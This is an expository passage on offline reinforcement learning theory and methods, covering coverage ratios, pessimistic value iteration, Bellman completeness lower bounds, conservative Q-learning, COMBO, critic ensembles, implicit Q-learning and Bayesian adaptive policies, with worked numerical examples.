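Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use C\* to place datasets on a scale. A log of an expert at work is at one end, with a C\* of 1. Imitation works well there, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A log that covers everything is at the other end. If it covers 1,000 pairs equally, C\* is at most 1,000, and older offline methods achieve a loss proportional to 1/√N. Rashidinejad and colleagues asked whether one method could do as well as possible along the whole scale without being given the dataset's C\*.

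Picking the arm with the best average reward in the log doesn't reliably improve as the log grows. For any log of at least 500 records, there is provably a two-armed bandit on which this rule loses a fixed amount on average. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.9, and the other gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, but appears only about once in the whole log. There is a 24% chance that the second arm appears and every record of it is a 1. The agent then picks it and loses 0.4 on average, which makes the overall average loss just under 0.1 whether the log has 500 records or a million. A pessimistic agent would avoid the rarely recorded arm.

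The table gives their results for pessimism, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Problem | Upper limit on the pessimistic rule's loss | Lower limit for every method's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one decision | √(C\*/N) | √(C\*/N) if C\* ≥ 2; exponentially small in N if C\* < 2 |
| Several states, one decision | √(S(C\*−1)/N) + S/N | the same |
| Many steps | √(S·C\*/((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C\*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |

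In the one-state problem, imitation beats the pessimistic lower-confidence-bound rule when the ratio is below 2. The best arm is then expected to have more than half of the records, so an agent can ignore the rewards and pick the most common arm. At a ratio of 1.5, the upper bound on imitation's loss is 0.003 after 100 records and below 0.00001 after 200, while the pessimistic rule's bound is still around 0.1. Above a ratio of 2, the most common arm may be a bad one, and imitation can fail completely.

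Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single margin size makes a pessimistic agent optimal at both a ratio of 1.5 and a ratio of 6. With a huge margin, the agent picks the most common arm regardless of the averages, and with no margin it picks the arm with the best average.

The result is different when there are several states. Suppose the hall is dry on 60% of days and wet on 40%. In the log, 40% of the records show the right door on a dry day, 27% the right door on a wet day and 33% a wrong door on a wet day. The ratio is only 1.5, but an agent that copies the most common choice takes the wrong door on every wet day, no matter how long the log is. A pessimistic agent also uses the rewards, so with enough records it finds the right door.

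For these problems, the pessimistic rule matches the lower limit across the whole scale, up to logarithmic factors. The S/N term comes from rare states. A state that comes up once in N records on average has a 37% chance of being absent from the log, in which case no method can learn the right action there from the data. With 100 states and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.01 at a ratio of 1 and 0.11 at a ratio of 2. Four times the data cuts the loss to a quarter at a ratio of 1, where the log comes from the expert, but only to about half at a ratio of 2.

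In problems with many steps, the two limits don't match. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that pessimism also achieves a loss proportional to 1/N when almost all of the log comes from an expert. They conjecture that pessimism is optimal everywhere, and they confirm the dependence on C\* in an example with three steps. A general proof is difficult because an action's estimate includes the estimated value of later states, so many records of the right action don't ensure that the agent picks it.

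### How much data the best method needs

The (1−γ)⁵ in the table makes long tasks look extremely expensive. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it. To come within ε of the best return, their method needs a number of records proportional to

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier figure had (1−γ)⁵ in the denominator. With 100 states, a ratio of 5, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 0.2 out of a maximum return of 10, the requirement falls from 1.25 billion to 12.5 million. At a discount factor of 0.99, the saving is a factor of 10,000.

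The algorithm is a form of pessimistic value iteration that estimates transition probabilities by counting. For a state-action pair that isn't in the dataset, it subtracts a margin as large as the highest possible return, which lowers the pair's value to 0, the lowest possible return in this setting. This has the same effect as treating the pair as if it led to a halt state worth 0.

The saving comes from making the margin variance-based and using every record in every backup. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead split the log into batches, one for each backup, to simplify their proof. With a million records and a discount factor of 0.99, the split leaves roughly 700 records for each backup.

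Li and colleagues also relax the coverage condition, by replacing d\*(s, a) with 1/S wherever it is larger than that:

$$C^*_{\text{clipped}}=\max_{s,a}\frac{\min\{d^*(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^b(s,a)}$$

With 100 states, the pair that accounts for 10% of the best policy's visits and 2% of the log now has a ratio of 0.5. Once a pair makes up a large enough share of the log, the agent doesn't need records of it in proportion to the best policy's visits. The earlier derivation shows that the average margin is still at most √(S·C/N) as long as every pair on the best route makes up at least 1/(S·C) of the log.

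A matching lower limit shows that no method can improve on this growth rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The result also holds for small logs, whereas one earlier method for tasks of H steps reached the best rate only once the log exceeded about H⁹·S·C\* records. For 20 steps, H⁹ alone is 512 billion. The theorem shows how the need for data grows with the task, but it gives very little guidance on how much to collect because the constants are loose. In the example above, the proof guarantees success only with more than 38 trillion records, while the lower limit rules out success only below about 500.

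The agent's model of the environment can be badly wrong in most places, as long as the log covers the best policy's route. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are ten million transition probabilities, but the theorem can apply to logs with fewer records than that. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, known rewards and independent records, although consecutive steps of a real trip depend on each other.

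### Too many states to count

A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so counting visits to each state is useless, and so is a limit that grows with the number of states, S. The theory then works with a function class, the set of all Q-functions that the agent can choose from, such as those that a given neural network can represent. The logarithm of the number of functions in this class replaces S in the limits.

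The function class must contain the right answer, a condition called realizability. This is usually enough in ordinary prediction problems, but not in reinforcement learning. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which repeated backups diverge even with unlimited data and a class that contains the true values.

A small example with two states and no rewards shows the mechanism. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself, so both true values are 0. Every function in the class gives the first state some value θ and the second 2θ, so θ = 0 is correct. Suppose the agent starts with θ = 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the backup sets both states to 1.98. No function in the class gives both states that value, so the agent takes the closest fit, which is θ = 1.19. Each round multiplies θ by about 1.19, and after 50 rounds it is above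 5,000.

Theorists rule this out by assuming Bellman completeness, which means that backing up any function in the class gives a result that is also in the class. Switching to a bigger network can violate this assumption. Adding functions to a class never removes the right answer, but the backups of the new functions may lie outside the enlarged class.

Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration needs even stronger assumptions. It subtracts a margin from the value of each state-action pair, and the result may not be in the function class, so they assume the class contains the Bellman backup of every possible function. Their method also needs a valid margin for each pair separately, which is hard to get outside linear problems.

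### Pessimism about whole value functions

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the separate margins. For each policy π, their method keeps every function in the class that nearly satisfies the Bellman backup on the log. It takes the lowest value that any of these functions gives at the starting state s₀, and picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

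$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}} f(s_0,\pi)$$

F_{π,ε} is the set of surviving functions for the policy π, and ε is the error the method tolerates.

Suppose a lift stops at one of two unfamiliar floors with equal probability, and two value functions fit the logged data. In one, the upper floor is worth 8 and the lower 2, and in the other the values are swapped. A separate lower bound for each floor gives 2 for both, so the lift looks worth 2 (ignoring discounting). But under either function the lift is worth 5, and the method of Xie and colleagues also gives 5. The separate bounds give a lower value because they combine worst cases that can't both be true.

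The loss in this guarantee is again proportional to the square root of a coverage ratio divided by the number of records, but the ratio is less demanding. It compares how badly functions in the class can violate the Bellman backup on the policy's route with how badly they violate it on the log. If the class generalises correctly from one place to another, records from the first also cover the second. For example, records of a driver taking a bend at 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second can cover 1.3 in this sense, even though the simple ratio of visits is infinite.

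For regions the data don't cover, Xie and colleagues add a term for the disagreement among the surviving functions. If the functions all agree about such a region, it adds nothing to the loss. In linear problems with few actions, the method needs about d times fewer records than Jin and colleagues' method, where d is the number of features. But it assumes that the class, at least approximately, satisfies Bellman completeness and contains every candidate policy's Q-function.

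An agent can also apply pessimism to a set of dynamics models. In the version that Jiang and Xie describe, the agent keeps every model that makes the recorded transitions nearly as probable as the best-fitting model does, then picks the policy whose lowest return across those models is highest. In the earlier example of the room with one door, the agent stays, as it does under MOReL. This approach needs a class of models that contains the true dynamics, which can be a strong requirement because a model has to predict the whole next state, including details that don't affect reward.

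The agent's behaviour also depends on what it is pessimistic about. If it minimises its worst-case loss against the best policy in each surviving model, it goes through the door with probability 2/9, the mixture that limited the loss to 3.1. Jiang and Xie note that if it instead maximises its worst-case improvement over a reference policy, it never does worse than that policy as long as the true model is in the set. This guarantee is useful when replacing a system that already works.

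### What survives in deep networks

Searching over all policies is impractical, so Xie and colleagues also give a version that alternates between finding the most pessimistic surviving function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions to which this function assigns high values. Both steps are efficient in linear problems. With neural networks, Jiang and Xie report that the first step is difficult to train, and that a practical implementation went back to ordinary Bellman updates, which breaks the guarantee. Jin and colleagues' guarantee also fails if their margins are computed from the last layer of a network.

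The limit on the agent's loss would be of little use even if an implementation followed the theory exactly. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent so many functions that the logarithm of their number is about 22 million. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a ratio of 1, ignoring constants, the agent would need about 220 billion records before the limit fell below the highest possible return. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than counting functions would suggest, but Jiang and Xie describe the sharper measures used for ordinary prediction as hard to apply to offline reinforcement learning, because the training targets depend on estimates from the same data.

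Practitioners often use a simpler safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy's action choices and the driver's. Jiang and Xie consider it a weak way to enforce coverage. It applies to one action at a time, and a policy that is only twice as likely as the driver to take each of 20 actions in a row is about a million times as likely to take the whole sequence. The penalty also grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. If the new policy always takes an action that the driver took once in a thousand visits, the penalty is 6.9, and a large enough error in the action's estimated value would outweigh it. Jiang and Xie cite similar findings for language models trained on human feedback, where KL penalties alone didn't keep the policies within the data.

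### Why coverage and a correct candidate may not be enough

Bellman completeness is the least natural of these assumptions, and theorists tried for years to do without it. In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that good coverage and a function class containing the true value function are not enough. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021).

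The difficulty starts with testing candidate value functions, because the test can favor an inconsistent one. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Candidate f values these states at 0 and 10 and the action at 5. Candidate g values both states at 6 and the action at 5. Ignoring rewards and discounting, f is consistent because its next-state values average 5, and g is inconsistent because its next-state values average 6. But each record shows only one next state, so the agent compares the action's value with that state's value. The squared difference is always 25 for f and always 1 for g, so g has the smaller error despite being inconsistent.

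If the log contained many records of the same state-action pair, the agent could average over the next states and see that f is right. With a simulator, it could draw a second next state from the same pair. An agent with only a log of camera images can do neither. Completeness guarantees that some function in the class equals the backup of f, so the agent can estimate how much of the squared difference comes from chance and subtract it.

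Foster and colleagues show that without completeness, the number of records the agent needs can grow with the number of states, S. Their environments have two actions, and the class has only two functions, which include the Q-function of every policy. The log covers every policy with a ratio of at most 16. With fewer than about S^(1/3) records, any method still loses a constant fraction of the highest possible return in some of these environments. If each state is an image of 100 black-and-white pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and S^(1/3) is about ten billion.

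The log in this construction contains states that no policy can reach, a condition Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. A broader log isn't automatically better, because the extra records create misleading correlations between reachable and unreachable states, and the agent can't tell which records to discard.

A second theorem covers logs that real policies could have produced. The number of records required is then at least about the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C is an upper bound on the coverage ratio for all policies. At C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, 2^(C/32) is only 4, so the bound is trivial. At C = 640 it is about a million. Both theorems concern the worst case, and learning from a particular log with a particular network may be much easier. But they apply to every offline method, pessimistic or not, and pessimism can't make up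 for an unsuitable function class.

Some methods do not require completeness, but each has a drawback. Jiang and Xie describe a 2022 method by Zhan and colleagues that needs coverage of only the best policy. It uses two function classes, one containing the best policy's value function and the other containing the ratios between that policy's visits and the log's. The data it needs grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the loss takes 64 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the methods above. Another method compares candidates in pairs and groups all state-action pairs to which both candidates give similar values. It needs no further function class, but the log must cover an artificial process built from those groups, and this condition is hard to interpret.

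The same obstacle affects tuning. Jiang and Xie note that most methods can't use logged data to choose between two trained Q-networks, even when one of them is exactly right. This gives a theoretical reason for the difficulty that Kidambi and colleagues avoided by running their policies in the real environment.

Pessimism can also fail despite an excellent coverage ratio if the log omits something the driver knew. Suppose he took door 3 only when a colleague radioed that the corridor was clear, and nobody recorded the calls. Door 3 then has hundreds of good records and a narrow margin, so a pessimistic robot without a radio will take it even when the corridor is blocked. Treating the whole history of observations as the state may help if the missing fact can be inferred from that history, but the log must then cover entire histories, and the ratio can again grow exponentially with the length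 of the task.

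## How does conservative Q-learning lower values without measuring uncertainty?

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) makes value estimates pessimistic without the counts or ensembles that other methods use to estimate uncertainty. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) changed the Q-network's training objective to lower the value of any action that the agent chooses more often than it appears in the dataset.

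### Lowering some actions and raising others

Ordinary training on a log moves each Q-value towards its Bellman backup by minimising the squared difference between them. CQL adds two terms in front:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{s,a\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\frac12\,\mathbb E_{s,a\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

D is the dataset, y is the backup computed from the previous Q-values, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The distribution μ supplies the actions to penalise and usually stays close to the agent's current policy. Minimising the loss lowers the Q-values of actions drawn from μ and raises those of recorded actions, in both cases at states from the dataset.

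If the agent stores its Q-values in a table, it can adjust each entry separately. Let β(a|s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. Leaving out the state's share of the log, which multiplies everything equally, the part of the loss that contains one entry is

$$\alpha\,(\mu-\beta)\,Q+\tfrac12\,\beta\,(Q-y)^2$$

Its derivative, α(μ − β) + β(Q − y), is zero at the minimum, so

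$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

The value falls if the agent takes the action more often than the driver did, and rises if the agent takes it less often.

Suppose a corridor forks. The driver turned left 80% of the time and right 20%, while the agent's current policy does the reverse. Set α to 1, let μ be the agent's policy, and assume that the backups are exactly right:

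| Action | Driver | Agent | Backup | Adjustment | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | +0.75 | 5.75 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

The true value of the agent's policy is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6, or 5.8. Under the new Q-values, it is 3.55, which is 2.25 too low. But the agent now overvalues turning left by 0.75, so CQL's lower bound applies to the policy's value, not to each action's value. The driver's own policy is worth 5.2 under both sets of values, because the two adjustments cancel out when weighted by how often he takes each action.

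Kumar and colleagues deliberately accepted the overvalued action. Without the term that raises the Q-values of recorded actions, the Q-value of left would fall by 0.25 and that of right by 4. Both would then be lower bounds on the true values, but the policy's estimated value would be 3.25 too low.

The ratio μ/β measures how unusual an action is for the driver, not how little the agent knows about it. Arm B had only 4 of the 429 trials in the earlier log, so for an agent that always pulls B, CQL lowers the arm's value by about 106α. If the log were a hundred times as long with the same proportions, B's confidence margin would shrink from 0.50 to 0.05, but CQL would still deduct about 106α. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the number of records instead of by β, so the deduction shrinks as data accumulate. In the standard version, the designer has to reduce α instead.

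### The log-sum-exp version

After the update at the fork, the agent prefers left, so a penalty aimed at its old policy no longer fits. In practice, CQL recomputes μ continually. It picks the μ that maximises the expected Q-value plus a bonus for randomness (the entropy of μ), which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Substituting this softmax policy gives the version that most implementations use:

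$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb E_{a\sim\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]+\frac12\,\mathbb E_{s,a\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The log-sum-exp is a smooth stand-in for the maximum, so the loss presses hardest on whichever action currently has the highest value.

With backups of 5 for left and 6 for right and no penalty, a softmax policy turns right 73% of the time. With α = 1, the Q-values settle at about 5.27 for left and 4.93 for right. The policy then turns right 42% of the time, which is between 73% and the driver's 20%. The estimate of the policy's value is only 0.29 too low. However, an agent that always took the action with the higher Q-value would now turn left, the worse choice.

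The bracketed term after α also equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax policy gives to the recorded action, which is the usual loss for training an agent to imitate. CQL therefore mixes Q-learning with imitation, with α setting the weight on imitation, and a very large α makes the softmax policy copy the driver.

The driver never used door 7, so no record raises its value and no backup gives it a target. If the values are stored in a table, every round of training lowers door 7's value further, without limit. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis by assuming that the driver takes every action with some positive probability. In a neural network, door 7's value also depends on how the network generalises from the recorded doors.

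A robot with continuous torques has infinitely many actions, so Kumar and colleagues have to estimate the sum. For each state, they sample 10 actions at random and 10 from the current policy, then weight them to get the estimate. The estimate is noisy for a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. On several tasks with that hand, a variant that weights actions from the previous policy did better.

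### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem covers the objective with a chosen μ. It says that with high probability, the estimated value V̂ of the agent's policy π satisfies, for every recorded state s,

$$\hat V(s)\le V(s)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\chi^2(s_t)\Big]+\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\frac{C\,R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s_t)}}\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad\chi^2(s)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s))^2}{\beta(a|s)}$$

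Here n(s) is the number of records of a state, C is a constant that depends on how noisy the environment is, and both sums run over the states that the policy visits from s onwards. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the quantity in the second line as the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies. At the fork, this divergence is 2.25, the same as the underestimate. If every later state had the same divergence, the underestimate would grow to 22.5 at a discount factor of 0.9 and to 225 at 0.99.

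The result holds under several conditions. The Q-values have to be in a table, each update must minimise the loss exactly, and μ must equal the agent's policy. Sampling errors in rewards and transitions have to shrink as 1/√n. Finally, α must be large enough for the penalty to cover those errors:

$$\alpha>\frac{C\,R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s\in D}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}\;\chi^2(s)}$$

With exact backups, any positive α is enough. With real data, the required α falls as records accumulate, but it rises as the agent's policy approaches the driver's. If the agent copies him exactly in even one state, χ² is zero there and no finite α meets the condition. The penalty has vanished and the sampling error has not. (The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the bound may still hold.)

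The log-sum-exp version needs another condition, because the agent's policy may lag behind the softmax of its latest Q-values. The theorem holds if the total variation distance between the two is at most χ² divided by the largest ratio of softmax to driver probability. At the fork, this limit is 0.56 for a policy that turns right 80% of the time and 0.14 for the settled policy. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues trained the policy more slowly than the Q-network. They also extend the bound to neural networks, but only under the idealised assumption that training changes the network almost linearly, and they leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

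A further theorem shows that maximising CQL's values is equivalent to maximising the return in a Markov decision process built from the log, minus α/(1 − γ) times the average χ² over the states that the policy visits there. Lowering the values this way therefore also keeps the policy close to the driver's, and does so much more strongly than the Kullback–Leibler penalty that Jiang and Xie consider weak. In the earlier example of an action that the driver took once in a thousand visits, the Kullback–Leibler penalty is 6.9, while χ² is 999.

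### The results of 2020 and the choice of α

Kumar and colleagues added CQL to standard algorithms with only about 20 lines of code. It roughly matched the best earlier methods on D4RL datasets recorded by a single policy, and did much better on data that mixed different policies. With half-random, half-expert-style mixtures for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, CQL scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5, while the best competitor on each scored 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. In the two largest mazes for a four-legged robot, CQL scored about 15 and every other method scored 0. Plain imitation scored higher than CQL on some tasks, including one in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen (56.9 to 40.3).

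On five Atari games, CQL had its largest advantage when data was scarce. Using 1% of the recorded steps, it scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, while the best competing method scored 384. With 10% of the steps, it lost narrowly on two of the five games.

Later methods have beaten these scores, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* still describes penalizing actions and states outside the dataset as the principle behind most offline algorithms in 2026.

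Comparing predicted and actual returns is more informative about pessimism. The table gives the predicted value of each trained policy minus its real discounted return on three Hopper datasets. BEAR keeps the policy close to the driver's without changing the Q-values, and "lowest of 20" takes the minimum over 20 Q-networks.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
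| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

CQL underestimated the values of its policies in all three cases, as the theory predicts for a large enough α, and the version without the raising term underestimated them more. These results show that the bound can hold in deep networks, but three datasets for one robot are too few to show that it generally does.

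Kumar and colleagues also checked the Q-values that BEAR had learned for actions its policy was not supposed to take. On expert Hopper data, the best of several random actions had a higher Q-value than the recorded action. The difference grew during training, and the policy's performance eventually fell. CQL generally gave the recorded actions higher Q-values, and its performance didn't fall over the same number of steps. BEAR's restriction on the policy had left the false values in place, where they could still affect what the policy learned.

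The penalty strength α needed adjusting from one setting to another. For Atari, Kumar and colleagues set α to 0.5 with the first 20% of an agent's recorded steps, to 1 with 10% of all steps, and to 4 with 1%. The theory suggests that with a tenth of the data, α should be about 3.2 times as large, so a factor of 4 is in the right range. For robots, they compared a fixed α of 5 with an automatic rule, which raises α whenever the bracketed term after α in the log-sum-exp loss exceeds a budget and lowers α towards zero otherwise. The rule did better on the standard robots and much better in the mazes. But someone still has to choose the budget. Kumar and colleagues used 10 for the standard robots and 5 for the robot hand and a kitchen robot.

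Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to such settings and can settle on poor policies without any sign that something is wrong.

CQL is also sensitive to the mix of data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and found that CQL's scores fell as the share of random data rose. The χ² penalty may be one reason. Suppose an expert always takes the best of ten doors, and random behaviour picks among all ten equally. If half the records come from the expert, the χ² penalty for always taking the best door is 0.8. If only a tenth do, it is 4.3, about five times as large. This applies only in states that both kinds of behaviour reach, and a penalty that adapts to each state can reduce the effect.

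### States missing from the log

CQL lowers values only in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues restricted it deliberately, because Q-learning on recorded transitions needs values nowhere else during training.

The loss therefore has no term for the cold store behind door 7, and the theorem doesn't cover it either. The Q-network's values there could be low if the lowering it learned in the hall generalises, or they could be very high. PessORL, a later method, adds a penalty on unfamiliar states themselves.

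Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, extended CQL to states that a dynamics model can imagine. COMBO trains on a mixture of recorded transitions and rollouts, lowers the values of state-action pairs from the rollouts, and raises the values of recorded pairs. With a table, the update is

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{f\,d(s,a)+(1-f)\,\rho(s,a)}$$

where d is the pair's share of the log, ρ is its share of the agent's rollouts, and f is the fraction of training data that comes from the log. (The formula assumes that the rollouts used for training also come from the agent's policy.)

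With f at one half, COMBO deducts 2α from a pair that appears only in rollouts and adds 2α to a pair that appears only in the log. That deduction is the largest COMBO can make, while CQL's grows without limit as an action becomes rarer in a state. COMBO's deduction is also the same whether the imagined pair lies just past the driver's usual route or far inside the cold store, and however accurate the model is there. MOPO instead bases its penalty on an estimate of the model's error.

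The guarantee is also weaker in one respect. For a large enough α, COMBO's average value at the starting states doesn't exceed the true one, but its values in other recorded states may be too high. Yu and colleagues give a condition under which COMBO is less pessimistic than CQL about recorded states. They expect this condition to hold in practice, but no one can check it from the log, because it depends on the driver's action probabilities in states the driver may never have visited.

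The COMBO paper tested its method on three tasks that the recorded behaviour was not meant to solve. Two came from the MOPO experiments. In the third, a robot arm had to close a door after training on recordings of it opening one.

| Task | Best recorded episode | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah jumps while running | 1,809 | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Four-legged robot runs at 30° | 2,312 | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
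| Arm closes a door | 100% | 98% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

CQL did worst on all three tasks, as expected, because it never trains on states outside the log. The COMBO paper suggests that MOPO and MOReL did worse than COMBO because their uncertainty estimates were inaccurate, and it shows that MOPO's estimate predicts the model's true error poorly on the first two tasks. That explanation is doubtful for the jumping task, where MOPO did no better even when its penalty was the model's true error.

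On twelve ordinary D4RL datasets, COMBO averaged 66.8, slightly above MOReL's 64.4. The paper lists COMBO as best on nine, though plain imitation scored slightly higher on one of those. Small gaps in this comparison mean little, since it gives CQL a score of 86.6 on Hopper's medium data, where Kumar and colleagues list 58.0.

COMBO also tries to choose α and f without running the robot. From a small set of candidates, it picks the setting that gives imagined pairs the lowest values relative to recorded ones. This avoids the tuning problem that weakens the MOReL results, but the rule probably favours strong penalties, since a larger α tends to lower those relative values. COMBO can't penalise a state that no rollout reaches, and its implementation largely follows MOPO, which keeps rollouts short.

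### The lowest of many critics

A simpler way to get pessimistic values is to train many Q-networks, often called critics, and use the lowest estimate. In the Hopper results above, the lowest of 20 critics was still too high by as much as 885,000, but An, Moon and colleagues showed in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) that this approach can work with enough critics. Their method, SAC-N, is soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, with N critics instead of the usual two. It outscored CQL on the D4RL robots, but it needed up to 500 critics for Hopper.

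The statistics of minima help explain the number. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 2 is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 10 is 1.54 below, and the lowest of 500 is 3.04 below. The minimum therefore behaves like a lower confidence bound whose margin grows very slowly with the number of critics, N. If the critics all make the same error, adding more of them doesn't lower the minimum.

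An and colleagues found that the same small change in action often raised the critics' value estimates together, so the policy could make that change without the estimates diverging. Their second method, EDAC, adds a loss term that discourages the estimates from rising in the same direction. EDAC needed at most 50 critics for Hopper. RAVL uses the same kind of loss term.

In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found a flaw in how such methods compute their backups. SAC-N, EDAC and RAVL train every critic towards one shared target, which contains the lowest value at the next state. Lowering that target to make the agent more pessimistic can raise the critics' values elsewhere. Suppose a critic fits a straight line to values at two recorded speeds, 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second, and extends it to 1.6. If the target at 1.2 drops by 1, the line tilts and the value at 1.6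 rises by 1. Because the critics share a target, they all make this error together, so even the lowest of their values is too high.

One remedy is to give each critic its own target, computed from its own values, so that disagreement about later states carries back to earlier ones. The agent subtracts a multiple of this disagreement only when it chooses actions. This version did far better than earlier methods in the difficult mazes. SAC-N and RAVL do well on the standard robot tasks with shared targets, so sharing targets isn't always harmful. Ensembles that save computation by having the critics share part of one network didn't match ensembles of fully separate networks.

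### Never evaluating an unrecorded action

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which removes the source of the false values instead of lowering them. Its backups use only actions in the log, so door 7's value never enters the calculation.

IQL trains a second network, V, to estimate how good the better recorded actions are in each state. The loss is an asymmetric squared error, which weights an error by τ when the action's Q-value is above V and by 1 − τ when it is below. The Q-network then learns from the backup r + γV(s′). At the fork, the driver went left 80% of the time for a value of 5 and right 20% of the time for a value of 6. V is therefore 5.20, the average, at τ = 0.5. It rises to 5.69 at τ = 0.9 and 5.96 at τ = 0.99, but it can never exceed 6, the value of the best recorded action.

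IQL obtains a policy by imitating the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. If the weights are proportional to the exponential of three times the value, the agent turns right 83% of the time. IQL imitates only in recorded states, so, like CQL, it doesn't train the robot specifically for the cold store.

IQL also doesn't lower its estimates when there is little data. In the other fork example, the left room had arms A, B and C, and the right room had arm D, which averaged 0.75 over 400 trials. At τ = 0.9, IQL estimates the left room's value at 0.71 and ranks the right room higher. At τ = 0.99, it estimates the left room's value at 0.79 and ranks the left room higher, because arm B averaged 0.90 in its four trials.

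## Do agents learn better with less pessimism?

MOReL, CQL and IQL all fix what the robot does about door 7 before it starts work, and nothing it sees afterwards changes its policy. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that offline training should produce an agent that adapts. In their Bayesian approach, the agent considers many models of the environment that fit the log, gives each a probability, and learns the policy that earns the most on average across them. The log doesn't determine which model is right, so what the agent observes on the job is useful evidence, and the policy needs a memory to use it.

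### Trying an option and turning back

Let 𝓜 be the set of models m that fit the log, and let p give their probabilities. A strictly pessimistic agent and a Bayesian agent then solve different problems:

$$\text{pessimistic:}\;\max_\pi\min_{m\in\mathcal M}J(\pi,m)\qquad\qquad\text{Bayesian:}\;\max_\pi\,\mathbb E_{m\sim p}\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

Suppose an agent has 100 pulls on two arms. The log shows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arm isn't in the log, and the agent assigns equal probability to it giving 0.8 every time or 0.2 every time.

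| Policy | Total if the unseen arm pays 0.8 | Total if it pays 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the known arm | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always pull the unseen arm | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Try the unseen arm once, then keep the better one | 80 | 49.7 | 64.9 |

A pessimistic agent always pulls the known arm, which avoids a loss of 0.3 but gives up a possible gain of 30. An agent needs memory to achieve this gain, because any fixed mix of the two arms also averages 50.

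The Bayesian rule differs from optimism, though. In the room with one door, staying is worth 5, and going through for good is worth either 9 or −9. If the two outcomes are equally likely, going through is worth 0 on average, so a Bayesian agent stays, as MOReL does. Now suppose the agent can come back, and walking through the door in either direction gives a reward of 0. In the bad case, the agent goes through, collects one reward of −1 and returns, which is worth about 2.7 in total. The average rises to 5.9, so the Bayesian agent goes through. MOReL still stays, because in its altered problem the agent can't leave HALT.

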